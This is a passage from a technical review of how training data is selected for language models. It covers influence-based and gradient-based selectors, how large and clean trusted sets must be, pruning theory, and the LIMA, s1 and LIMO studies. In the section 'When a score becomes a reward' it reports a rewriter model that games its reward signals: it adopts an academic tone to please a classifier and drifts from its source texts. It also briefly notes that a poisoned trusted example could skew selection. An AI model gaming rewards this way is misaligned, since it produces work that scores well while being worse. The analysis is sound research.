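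Selection can also happen after the model has written its responses. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores each response. The method, InfOES, measures the influence of each scored response as the inner product between its gradient and the average gradient on eight trusted prompts that represent the goal, such as harmlessness. In each round, InfOES discards the 15% of responses with the lowest influence and trains on the rest.

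A bad response can be good training data when the reward model gives it a low score. In one of their examples, a user asked which car parts to steal for money, and the model gave practical advice. The reward model scored the response −4.4, and its influence was positive because training on that score makes such advice less likely. Another response steered a user away from humiliating someone, but the reward model scored it −1.0. Its influence was negative because training would have discouraged a reasonable answer.

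Gong and colleagues tested InfOES with TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B (both 2023 models), three reinforcement learning algorithms and three sets of prompts. InfOES improved the final reward in 34 of 36 comparisons and matched the best result of ordinary training in about 20% fewer steps. The reduction in steps was largest when the prompts mixed safety with subjects such as mathematics and programming.

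In another experiment, models were trained on only the quarter of responses with the lowest influence. TinyLlama's test reward fell from −3.08 before training to −4.49, and Alpaca's fell from −2.21 to −2.53. Training on a random quarter raised the rewards to −2.04 and −1.29, and training on the highest-influence quarter raised them to −1.76 and −0.82. By the reward model's measure, then, some responses in ordinary training make the model worse. This measure is limited because the same kind of reward signal also determines the gradient on the trusted prompts. InfOES can catch scores that conflict with the rest, but if the reward model makes the same mistake everywhere, the trusted gradient will contain it too.

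### Choosing part of each batch

In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed, so the model can rescore examples without generating new text. The usual approach is to draw a large batch at each step, score every example and train on only some of them. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small trusted set and aims to choose the subset whose training step would most reduce the loss on that set.

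Because ranking by gradient agreement alone doesn't account for duplicates, GREATS builds the subset one example at a time and lowers the scores of the remaining candidates after each choice. If $S$ is the set of examples chosen so far, candidate $i$ has the score

$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_Q \;-\; \eta^2\, g_i^\top H \sum_{j \in S} g_j,$$

where $g_Q$ is the trusted gradient and $H$ is the Hessian of the trusted loss. The first term is the familiar one-step formula. The second estimates how much of that gain the chosen examples will already have achieved.

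If the trusted gradient is (1, 0.8) and the learning rate is 0.5, two copies of an example with gradient (1, 0) each start with a score of 0.5, and a third example with gradient (0, 1) starts with 0.4. GREATS can replace $H$ with the identity matrix to save computation. Choosing one copy then lowers the other's score to 0.25, so GREATS selects the third example next.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, however, the second copy would lose only a ten-thousandth of its score and still rank ahead of the third example. The correction matters only if the learning rate, the gradients or the curvature is large. In a test with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues predicted the actual change in loss more accurately when they included the Hessian term. Nikdan and colleagues found curvature negligible at the small learning rates they tested, so the correction may make little difference in much of fine-tuning.

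Scoring every batch is practical because the inner products don't require full gradients. For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and an error vector $b$. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2).$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes two products of vectors with 4,096 entries each, whereas each full gradient has almost 17 million entries. Longer texts require a sum over all pairs of tokens, so for a layer of this size the shortcut saves computation only up to about 45 tokens. With LoRA, whose gradients are much smaller, the limit is about 3 tokens, so computing the gradients directly is better.

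*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to pretraining. Unlike GREATS, it rescales each candidate's gradient the way the optimizer would, as LESS does for Adam. It also replaces the trusted set with pretraining documents that resemble the target benchmarks, because the benchmark questions were too unlike the training text and their gradients were too noisy.

The remaining change is to choose examples partly at random. OPUS chooses each candidate next with a probability proportional to $e^{U_i/\tau}$, where $U_i$ is the candidate's score. When $\tau$ is 0.1, a candidate that scores 1.0 is 2.7 times as likely to come next as one that scores 0.9. This makes the selection less dependent on the few documents that supply the target gradient at that step. OPUS also compresses the gradients, which keeps the extra computation to 4.7%.

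OPUS raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2 points over random selection. In further pretraining of Qwen3-8B-Base on scientific text, training on 0.5 billion tokens selected by OPUS gave better results than training on 3 billion tokens without selection. Both results are from pretraining, where the data is more varied than in most fine-tuning pools.

### The rest of the batch as a trusted set

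A batch also contains information about which of its own examples are noisy. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to select examples without a trusted set. Earlier methods of this kind looked for a subset whose gradient matched the whole batch's average gradient. The best match is the whole batch, so these methods can at most equal ordinary training. They also compare each example with an average that includes that example, which favors large, noisy gradients.

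Suppose a batch has three clean examples and one noisy one. Each clean example's gradient has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the other clean gradients. The noisy gradient has an inner product of 100 with itself and 0 with the others. If each example's score is the inner product of its gradient with the batch's average gradient, the noisy example scores 100/4 = 25 and each clean one scores (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.

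Chen and colleagues' method, LOOM, leaves each example out of its own comparison. In a batch of $n$ examples, the score is

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j.$$

The noisy example now scores 0, and each clean one scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. If the batch is a random sample of the pool, $c_j$ is an unbiased estimate of how well the example's gradient agrees with the pool's average gradient. LOOM then selects examples one at a time, avoiding redundant ones, and gives the selected examples different weights.

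### When half a batch beats the whole

It may seem odd that throwing away half of a batch could improve a training step. The explanation is that the batch's average gradient is only an estimate of the pool's average gradient, and very noisy examples make the estimate worse. Chen and colleagues define an example's signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the pool's average gradient divided by the expected squared length of the example's deviation from it. In their simplest model, all examples contain the same signal and independent noise. The best $b$ out of $n$ examples, suitably weighted, then give a more accurate step than the plain average of the batch if

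$$\frac{\text{mean of the } b \text{ highest ratios}}{\text{harmonic mean of all } n \text{ ratios}} > \frac{n}{b}.$$

For four examples with ratios of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean of the best two is 1, and the harmonic mean of all four is 4/(1 + 1 + 10 + 10) = 0.18. The index on the left is therefore 5.5, above the threshold of 4/2 = 2. The expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is 0.5 for the best two examples and 1.375 for all four. If all four ratios were 1, the index would be 1, and using the whole batch would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.25.

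Giving noisy examples less influence produces the gain, even if none are discarded. Weighting all four examples by their ratios lowers the error to 1/2.2 = 0.45, slightly better than dropping two. Results were similar in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, where LOOM averaged 56.5 when it kept half of each batch and 56.6 when it reweighted the whole batch.

Chen and colleagues estimated indices between 2 and 6 in real fine-tuning batches. ScienceQA, whose examples are short and similar, had the lowest. LOOM's advantage over full-batch training grew with the index across seven models and four tasks (rank correlation 0.86).

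### LOOM compared with trusted-set selection

The main tests covered general knowledge (MMLU), science questions, grade-school mathematics and coding. Each selector kept 64 of 128 candidates per step, while full-batch training used all 128. The table gives averages over the four tasks and four runs. It includes UDS, from *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025). UDS combines measures of usefulness and diversity, and it also needs no trusted set.

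| Method | Outside data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | None | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | None | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Matching the batch average (GradMatch) | None | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| RHO-LOSS | Reference model | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| GREATS | 5 trusted examples per task | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| OPUS | 256 held-out examples | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| UDS | None | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| LOOM | None | 56.5 | 70.9 |

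LOOM scored 2.3 and 2.4 points higher than full-batch training, 1.9 and 2.0 higher than GREATS, and 1.6 and 1.7 higher than OPUS. These tests suit a method like LOOM, which has no trusted set, because in most of them the training and test data came from the same kind of source. LOOM scores each example by comparing it with 127 others from the right distribution, while GREATS had only five trusted examples. But the small trusted set is unlikely to fully explain why GREATS did worse than LOOM, since OPUS had 256 held-out examples and scored only 0.3 points higher than GREATS.

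LOOM still has to compute gradients for the whole batch, so each step takes 5.4% longer than in ordinary training. It saves time by reaching the full batch's final accuracy in 57% of the steps. UDS ends about half a point lower but runs faster, because it computes gradients only for the selected examples. It reaches the same accuracy in 51% of the usual time, compared with 60% for LOOM.

Chen and colleagues also paired 20% of the training prompts with responses to other prompts. Corrupted examples made up 3.6% of LOOM's selections, compared with 9.8% for GREATS, 15.2% for UDS and 27.5% for GradMatch. With 40% of the responses corrupted, LOOM averaged 53.3, GREATS 50.1 and full-batch training 47.4. Mismatched responses, like coin-flip rewards, are a favorable case because their gradients have little in common.

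### When the whole batch shares the fault

LOOM rewards agreement with the majority, so it depends on the majority being right. Suppose a batch has four fraction problems, and three of them teach the student to add the denominators. For simplicity, let the three wrong examples have gradient (−1, 0) and the correct one (1, 0), the same as the trusted gradient. Each wrong example agrees with two others and disagrees with one, so its LOOM score is 1/3. The correct example disagrees with all three and scores −1. Scoring by agreement with the trusted gradient reverses the ranking, giving the correct example 1 and the wrong ones −1.

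Fine-tuning pools can have this problem. Safe answers appeared to be a minority in the original HealthCareMagic consultations, so a method that compares each answer with the rest of its batch could easily treat the unsafe ones as the standard.

Correct but unusual examples may also get too little weight. Chen and colleagues inspected the 500 MMLU training examples that LOOM weighted least in one run. Most had wrong or malformed answers or nearly repeated another example, but 19% were correct and well formed. When they combined the training data for all four tasks, grade-school mathematics made up only about 5% of the pool, and LOOM scored 54.3 on it, below the 55.1 for full-batch training. Comparing each example only with others from the same source raised the score to 57.9, but this requires knowing each example's source.

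When the pool doesn't match the target, a trusted set supplies information that the batch lacks. Chen and colleagues trained models on the mixed instruction pool from the LESS experiments, with small trusted sets for MMLU, TyDiQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Because the pool is mostly English, GREATS beat LOOM on the multilingual TyDiQA, by 1.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8 with Mistral 7B. LOOM did better on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and the two methods' averages were almost equal. Giving equal weight to the trusted gradient and the rest of the batch produced the highest averages, 64.1 for Llama and 61.2 for Mistral, about 0.8 points above GREATS.

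## How large, clean and representative the trusted set must be

Some of the methods above used very small trusted sets: nine examples for LESS on TyDiQA, eight prompts for InfOES and five examples per task for GREATS. Experiments that varied the size of the set suggest that this few can be enough when the target task is narrow. But a larger set doesn't help if its examples have wrong answers or come from the wrong task.

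### How many examples are enough

Yoon and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set for DVRL, their selector trained by reinforcement learning. They mislabeled 20% of the training examples and measured how many of the mislabeled examples were among those DVRL scored lowest. DVRL did reasonably well with 100 to 400 trusted examples on two tabular datasets and one dataset of clothing pictures. On Adult, one of the tabular datasets, 10 were enough.

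*GradAlign* varied the size of the trusted set on the Countdown puzzle. The trained model solved 32.7% of the test puzzles with 10 trusted puzzles, 32.1% with 30 and 34.0% with 100, compared with 10.4% for random selection. Ten trusted puzzles therefore gave almost all the benefit of 100, and the dip at 30 suggests that differences this small are noise.

So few can suffice because the trusted examples only have to supply a direction, while the pool supplies the content to be learned. Suppose each trusted gradient is a shared signal plus independent noise, and the expected squared length of the noise is $r$ times that of the signal. The average of $M$ such gradients then has a cosine with the signal of about

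$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/M}}.$$

If $r$ is 10, the cosine is 0.71 with 10 trusted examples, 0.87 with 30 and 0.95 with 100. Even at 0.71, the ranking may suffer less than the scores, because in a space with millions of dimensions the remaining noise is nearly perpendicular to most pool gradients. It therefore lowers all the scores by about the same factor and changes their order much less. Adding trusted examples does not reduce the noise in the pool problems' own gradients, which GradAlign estimates from only a few attempts per problem.

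Reward-based selectors benefit from a similar effect. If DVRL's trusted set happens to contain unusually hard examples, the loss on that set is higher in every round. DVRL compares each loss with the average of earlier losses on the same examples, so much of this error cancels.

This reasoning assumes the trusted examples all represent the same kind of task. Countdown is a single puzzle, quite unlike most of the problems in its pool. For a varied target, the trusted set also has to cover the different kinds of question. If one kind makes up 5% of the target, a random sample of 10 examples will miss it 60% of the time, and a sample of 100 only 0.6%. When the sample misses it, nothing in the trusted set leads the selector to choose training examples for it. The necessary size therefore depends on how common the rarest kind of question the developer cares about is.

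### Training on the trusted set instead

A developer who has correct examples could train on them directly. *GradAlign* tested this with its trusted problems from the 2022 AMC. Direct training led to higher accuracy on those problems than selection did, but the gain did not carry over to the 2023 AMC and the AIME.

Memorization is the likely reason. Training for 100 steps at 128 problems per step uses 12,800 problems, so with at most 200 trusted problems, each would come up at least 64 times. GradAlign never trains the model on the trusted problems and uses them only to choose which other problems to train on.

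Similarly, in Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the 1,000 trusted images were far more useful for guiding selection than as the only training data.

Training directly on the trusted set compares better with learned selection when the developer also trains on the pool. In Ren and colleagues' test with one-sided label errors, early stopping followed by fine-tuning on 100 trusted images came within 1.5 points of learned weights. Direct training also compares better when the trusted set is large. Shi and colleagues had 25,000 reviewed medical answers, and *SEAL* used a safe set as large as its pool. With that much trusted data, memorization is less of a concern, and a selector's extra computation is justified only if it performs better than direct training.

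### When the trusted set differs from the target

Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0), but the gradient for the questions that users will really ask is (0.6, 0.8).

| Candidate gradient | Cosine with trusted gradient | Cosine with real target |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The selector ranks the second candidate above the third, although the third would help most with the real target and the second would not help. Adding more trusted examples from the same source would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

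*GradAlign* lists such a mismatch as a limitation but does not measure a severe case. It does test a partial mismatch, since the AMC guided selection and the AIME is a harder contest. On the web collection WebInstruct, the relative gain over random selection was 7% on the 2023 AMC and 6% on the AIME. When half of the rewards were coin flips, the relative gain was larger on the AIME. The direction from the easier contest therefore seems useful for the harder one, although the AIME gain on WebInstruct was only 1.1 points and could be chance.

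A trusted set can also mix several tasks. GradAlign used one combined set for SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems. It scored 4.1 points higher than random selection on TheoremQA and 0.2 points higher on SuperGPQA. Averaging gradients gives more influence to the task with more examples or larger gradients, so a combined set may not serve both tasks equally. That may explain the difference, but these results can't confirm it.

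### Trusted sets built from benchmarks

OPUS, the pretraining method that selects part of every batch, gets its target direction from web documents that resemble benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues embedded the documents and the benchmarks' validation questions, ranked each document by its similarity to the closest question, and kept the top 30 million tokens, which they call a proxy.

A trusted set that resembles the evaluation benchmarks can inflate scores on them. The model may become more familiar with the benchmarks' topics and phrasing without becoming more capable in general. The selector could also pick web pages that contain actual benchmark questions, since these closely match the trusted set. Random selection doesn't favor such text, so part of any lead over it may come from targeting the benchmarks.

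Wang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2 XL on six benchmarks that were not used to build the proxy. OPUS averaged 40.1, compared with 39.4 for GREATS, the next best method, and 38.1 for random selection. The lead over random selection is weak evidence of general improvement, because half of it came from one diagnostic test of language understanding with two answer choices. On the two reading tests with four choices, OPUS scored 25.8% and 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

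The measurements on ordinary text are more convincing. On held-out web documents from ten subject areas, including health, history and computing, the OPUS model had the lowest or joint-lowest perplexity in every area. Selecting data toward the benchmarks had not made the model worse at predicting other text.

Matching the proxy to the benchmarks may not have been necessary. Across the ten target benchmarks, the matched proxy led to an average score of 41.75, compared with 41.03 for a standard proxy and 40.29 for random selection. The advantage over the standard proxy comes entirely from WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the scores were 48.1 with the matched proxy and 37.5 with the standard one. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Without WSC, the average is 41.4 with the standard proxy and 41.0 with the matched one.

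### Errors in the trusted set

Yoon and colleagues used correctly labeled trusted examples in their label-noise experiments, so the results do not show how many errors in the trusted set DVRL can tolerate. For a gradient selector, simple arithmetic shows that the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors.

Suppose each correct trusted example has gradient (1, 0). If 20% of the answers are wrong in unrelated ways, their gradients largely cancel, and the average is about (0.8, 0), which still points in the right direction. If the wrong answers all share a mistake with gradient (0, 1), the average is (0.8, 0.2). A pool example that teaches only this mistake then has a cosine of 0.24 with the average trusted gradient instead of zero, so it ranks above irrelevant examples.

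A single bad example can do more damage if its gradient is large. The average of 99 gradients of (0.1, 0) and one of (0, 10) is about (0.1, 0.1), so the one example turns the average direction by about 45 degrees. Anyone who can add an example to the trusted set could exploit this. Scaling every trusted gradient to the same length before averaging would reduce the turn to less than one degree.

An unbalanced set can mislead a selector even if every label is correct, as may have happened in Jha and colleagues' hate-speech experiment.

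The usefulness of the trusted answers also depends on how accurately attempts are graded against them. In the GradAlign experiments, another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the attempts with the reference answers. A consistent mistake by such a judge would affect the trusted gradient and the pool gradients in the same way, so the selector would count the shared error as agreement.

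### Fitting the quirks of a small set

Repeatedly using one small trusted set to select data favors choices that happen to suit those particular examples. Suppose 50 candidate subsets all produce models with a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each model on 100 trusted examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 50 scores would average about 89%, although that model is no better than the others. Real models share many of their mistakes, which reduces this overestimate. Trying more subsets increases it, and halving it requires four times as many trusted examples.

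Gradient selectors can overfit too, because the gradient computed on the trusted set contains noise specific to its examples. If a selector overfits, its improvement over random selection should be larger on the trusted problems than on new ones. *GradAlign* reports the scores needed for this comparison.

| Experiment | Gain on trusted problems | Gain on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, coin-flip rewards | 1.6 | 7.2 |
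| Contest mathematics, WebInstruct | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Countdown | 19.7 | 23.6 |
| TheoremQA | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The gain was larger on the test problems than on the trusted problems in four of the six cases, so there is no general sign of overfitting. SuperGPQA is a worrying exception, with a gain of almost 4 points on the trusted problems and almost none on the test. GradAlign selected data at most ten times in each of these runs. A search such as CLIMB-Disc, which measures 1,600 subsets against the same validation data, has far more chances to pick a subset that scores well only by luck.

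OPUS selects examples partly at random to avoid following the noise in each small proxy batch. Its average was 41.75, compared with 40.49 when it always took the highest-scoring examples, but one test, WSC, again accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the averages are 41.0 and 40.9.

### When a score becomes a reward

The risk grows when a model can create data to suit the score instead of choosing from a fixed pool. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite web text for pretraining, and compared three measures of quality as rewards. The fastText classifier judges text by its short word sequences. DataMan is a language model that rates text on criteria such as coherence and accuracy. Influence estimates how training on a text affects a model's performance on a reference task, much like the scores that gradient selectors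 use.

The fastText reward quickly rose to a high level because the rewriter learned to adopt an academic tone, which the classifier scores highly. The influence reward also failed, staying low and then dropping to zero when the rewriter stopped changing the text. Yu and Xiong suggest that this signal was too fine-grained to optimize. A single rewritten text changes a model very little, so differences in influence between versions of it may be mostly noise.

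DataMan worked best as a reward but poorly as a filter. When Yu and Xiong used the measures to select original web text for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score on 22 tasks was 25.6 with DataMan, 28.6 with fastText and 25.0 with random selection. A filter can only choose existing texts, and the classifier may overrate few of those, but a rewriter can produce any number of texts that the classifier overrates.

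Even with DataMan's score as a reward, the rewriter needed other rewards for preserving the meaning, structure and length of the original. Without them, the DataMan score rose quickly while the texts drifted from their sources. A smaller model pretrained partly on those texts scored 19.5, compared with 21.7 when the rewriter was trained with all the rewards and 18.9 when the model saw only original text. DataChef's recipe writer faces a similar risk, since it can rewrite data to raise a judge's score. Selectors that only choose from a pool have less room to raise their scores without improving the data.

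### Checks before relying on a selector

The separate test set must not be used for any decision, including the choice of method, budget and stopping point. If people will use the model for more than the target task, some of the tests should cover other tasks.

A developer can check how much the selection depends on chance by selecting data with one trusted sample and measuring the improvement on both that sample and a second one. A much larger improvement on the first is a sign of overfitting. Someone with 200 trusted examples could split them in half, and the Countdown results suggest that this would do little harm on a narrow task. But samples from the same source will share any systematic mistakes, so it is better if different people write or check the second one.

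The developer should also train one model on the trusted set alone and another first on the pool and then on the trusted set. The second is usually the stronger baseline, as it was on CIFAR-100.

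## When a small curated set beats the full corpus

Discarding training data saves computation, but it doesn't always give a better model. LESS and the best cluster selectors of Jha and colleagues beat training on the full pool in only about half of their tests. In some studies of reasoning models, 1,000 well-chosen examples do as well as 100,000, while in others accuracy keeps rising with more data. A mathematical model of pruning explains part of this disagreement.

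### A model of pruning

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyzes a linear classifier, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ normally distributed random numbers, and its true label is the sign of $x \cdot w_*$, where $w_*$ is a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The training labels come from a second vector, the generator $w_g$, so a label is wrong wherever the signs of $x \cdot w_g$ and $x \cdot w_*$ differ. A third vector, the pruning oracle $w_o$, determines which examples to keep. The oracle can also be wrong, like a selector with an imperfect trusted set.

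The learner fits a new classifier to the remaining examples by regularized least squares. It sees which examples the oracle keeps but not the vector $w_o$. Three cosines describe the situation:

$$\rho = \cos(w_g, w_*), \qquad \rho_* = \cos(w_o, w_*), \qquad \rho_g = \cos(w_o, w_g).$$

The first is the quality of the generator, the second the quality of the oracle, and the third how closely the two agree. The generator's share of wrong labels is

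$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \rho,$$

because two boundaries that meet at an angle $\theta$ disagree on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of all inputs. With $\rho = 0.9$, the angle is 25.8 degrees and 14.4% of the labels are wrong. With $\rho = 0.99$, 4.5% are wrong.

The same formula gives the trained classifier's error, using that classifier's angle to $w_*$. A classifier trained on the whole pool matches the generator more closely as the pool grows. With $\rho = 0.9$, its error settles at 14.4%, and only the oracle can lower it further, by changing which examples the classifier is trained on, since more data of the same kind doesn't help.

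### Easy and hard examples

The oracle measures an example's difficulty by the example's distance from the oracle's boundary, $|x \cdot w_o|$. A "keep hard" rule retains the examples close to the boundary, and a "keep easy" rule retains those far from it.

The better rule depends on the labels. Suppose the oracle is perfect and the generator has $\rho = 0.9$. At a distance of 1 from the true boundary, 98% of the generator's labels are correct, but at a distance of 0.1 only 58% are. Hard examples have most of the wrong labels, so keeping only easy examples removes most of the errors. With unlimited data, keeping only the 32% of examples that lie farther than 1 from the boundary lowers the learner's error from 14.4% to 1.3%.

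If all the labels are correct, keeping hard examples is better because there are no errors to avoid. Dohmatob and colleagues prove both results for the case where the oracle is excellent, data is plentiful and the share of the pool to keep is fixed.

They also compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones in four simulated situations, which combined a strong or poor generator with scarce or plentiful data. Keeping the whole pool gave the lowest error in three of the four. A small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only when the generator was strong and data was plentiful. The simulations did not include the keep-easy rule, which is the better one for a poor generator, so they do not rule out pruning for noisy pools.

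A stricter oracle also checks labels. It keeps an example only if the example passes the difficulty rule and its label matches the oracle's, much as developers discard solutions with wrong final answers. This removes every error the oracle can detect, but a wrong label stays in if the oracle and the generator make the same mistake.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on real images by training a classifier on part of ImageNet and using it both to label images and to judge their difficulty. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had been trained on only 160,000 images. When it had been trained on 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and came close to training on the true labels. Because one model did both jobs, the test provides little evidence about an oracle that is more accurate than the generator, which is the situation a trusted set is meant to create.

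The experiments in *Data Pruning* (2026) are closer to that situation. When many labels were corrupted, image classifiers failed badly if pruning kept the examples scored as hardest. Accuracy improved when pruning removed those examples first, and on two datasets one score did about as well as an oracle that knew which labels were corrupted. At the most extreme pruning levels, random selection beat every score, probably because such a small set needs a mix of easy and hard examples.

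### Training on only the hardest examples

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, worked out how far pruning can go when both the generator and the oracle are perfect. Let $N$ be the number of input dimensions and $P$ the number of examples, with $P$ much larger than $N$. Training on everything gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{N/P}$. The best pruning rule keeps only about $2N$ examples, and its error is

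$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6\pi}}\,\frac{N}{P} \approx 0.23\,\frac{N}{P}.$$

With 40 dimensions, training on all 4,000 examples gives an error of about 2.4%, while training on the best 80 gives 0.23%. If the pool grows to 400,000 examples, the error falls to 0.24% with the full pool and 0.0023% with the best 80.

The number $2N$ comes from a trade-off. Write $\phi = N/P$, let $p$ be the share of the pool that the rule keeps, and let $T$ be an example's distance from the boundary. For small errors, the error is about $\sqrt{K}/\pi$, where

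$$K = \frac{\phi}{p - \phi} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[T^2]\,\text{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}[T]^2},$$

and the averages run over the kept examples. The first factor favors keeping more of the pool. The variance favors keeping less, because least squares tries to match labels of +1 and −1 with a number that grows with distance, and it can do this exactly only if all the examples are equally far from the boundary. A thin band of examples nearly satisfies this condition. Its variance is proportional to $p^2$, so $K$ is proportional to $\phi p^2/(p-\phi)$, which is smallest at $p = 2\phi$. That makes $2\phi P = 2N$ examples.

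The band should be close to the boundary, where normally distributed examples are densest, so that a band with a given number of examples is as thin as possible. It shouldn't include the boundary itself, because distances there vary greatly relative to their average. Keeping the hardest examples is therefore slightly worse, with a constant of 0.27 instead of 0.23.

Much of the advantage of hard examples in this result thus comes from using least squares. Dohmatob notes that the slow full-data rate is typical of losses without an exponential tail, such as squared error. The next-token loss has an exponential tail, so fine-tuning may gain less from the same kind of pruning. However, *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) finds that pruned data can beat the full set in logistic regression, whose loss is closer to a language model's.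 In that case, with two overlapping clusters, the examples worth keeping were those far from the boundary.

When there are far fewer examples than dimensions and the oracle is perfect, the best rule is to keep the easiest 54% of examples. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, this lowers the error only from 47.5% to 47.1%. If the oracle is poor, keeping everything is better.

### LIMA, s1 and LIMO

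*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that fine-tuning needs little data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen or handwritten examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer this model's answers to those of the same LLaMA fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

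The two datasets came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Two tests on a smaller model were better controlled. Filtering answers from the Stack Exchange forums for quality and style raised the model's average rating by 0.5 points on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not raise it.

Two projects in early 2025 extended the idea to reasoning. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, which left 24,496. The final 1,000 included 384 questions from sources they considered especially good. They chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from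 it, favoring questions with long reasoning.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned separately on the selected set, the whole pool and other 1,000-example subsets. MATH500 contains contest problems easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
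| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |

The model trained on the selected set did about as well on AIME as the one trained on the full pool. AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gap is a single problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 in favor of the pool. The practical gain was that training took 7 GPU hours instead of 394.

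Dohmatob and colleagues list this result as a win for the small set, at 56.7 to 53.3. The model trained on the small set scored 56.7 with an extra technique at test time, in which the software adds the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop reasoning and makes it continue. The 59,000-example model was tested without it, so the fair comparison is 50.0 for the small set against 53.3 for the 59,000 examples.

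In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a small model could solve in a few attempts, then those that strong reasoning models solved too often, and balanced the rest across subjects. They chose solutions with clear steps and frequent checking. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the resulting 817 examples scored 57.1 on AIME 2024. The same model scored 50.2 when trained instead on OpenThoughts-114k, and 6.5 when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, below the 16.5 it scored without fine-tuning.

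Only the *s1* experiment compares a subset with the pool it came from. OpenThoughts and NuminaMath differ from the LIMO data in their problems and in who or what wrote the solutions. NuminaMath's solutions are much shorter, and a model trained to imitate them may stop writing long solutions.

A later test reversed the comparison with OpenThoughts. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the publicly released models eight times on each AIME 2024 problem. LIMO averaged 53.8, and OpenThinker, which OpenThoughts' developers trained on the 114,000 examples, averaged 64.2. The original s1 model averaged 35.8, well below its published score, which came from a single attempt at each problem. The OpenThoughts model that Ye and colleagues trained also scored 10 points below OpenThinker's published result on MATH500, so their training run probably didn't get the most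 out of the larger dataset.

Their smaller experiments are better evidence that the choice of examples matters. For the same 500 problems, training on the best solutions instead of the worst raised the AIME score by about 15 points. Replacing easy problems with hard ones raised it by 16 points, but the hard problems came from earlier AIME contests, so they also matched the test more closely. The base model mattered even more. An older Qwen model of the same size scored only 10.0 after training on the 817 examples, presumably because it had learned less mathematics in pretraining.

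In all of these projects, people designed the filters using their own ideas of what makes a good example, rather than training a selector on a trusted set.

### Where more data still helps

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME problems by difficulty and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on random samples of solutions generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table also includes the two public OpenThinker models, which were trained on data from other sources.

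| Training examples | 10 medium problems | 12 hard problems | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0 | 47.9 | 64.2 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 |

One thousand random examples were enough for the medium problems, which supplied about two thirds of the overall gain. Having long solutions in R1's style mattered far more than the subject of the examples, which fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that a small set teaches a way of working. The hard problems require a model to get many steps right in a row, and ten times as much data raised accuracy on them by 24 points.

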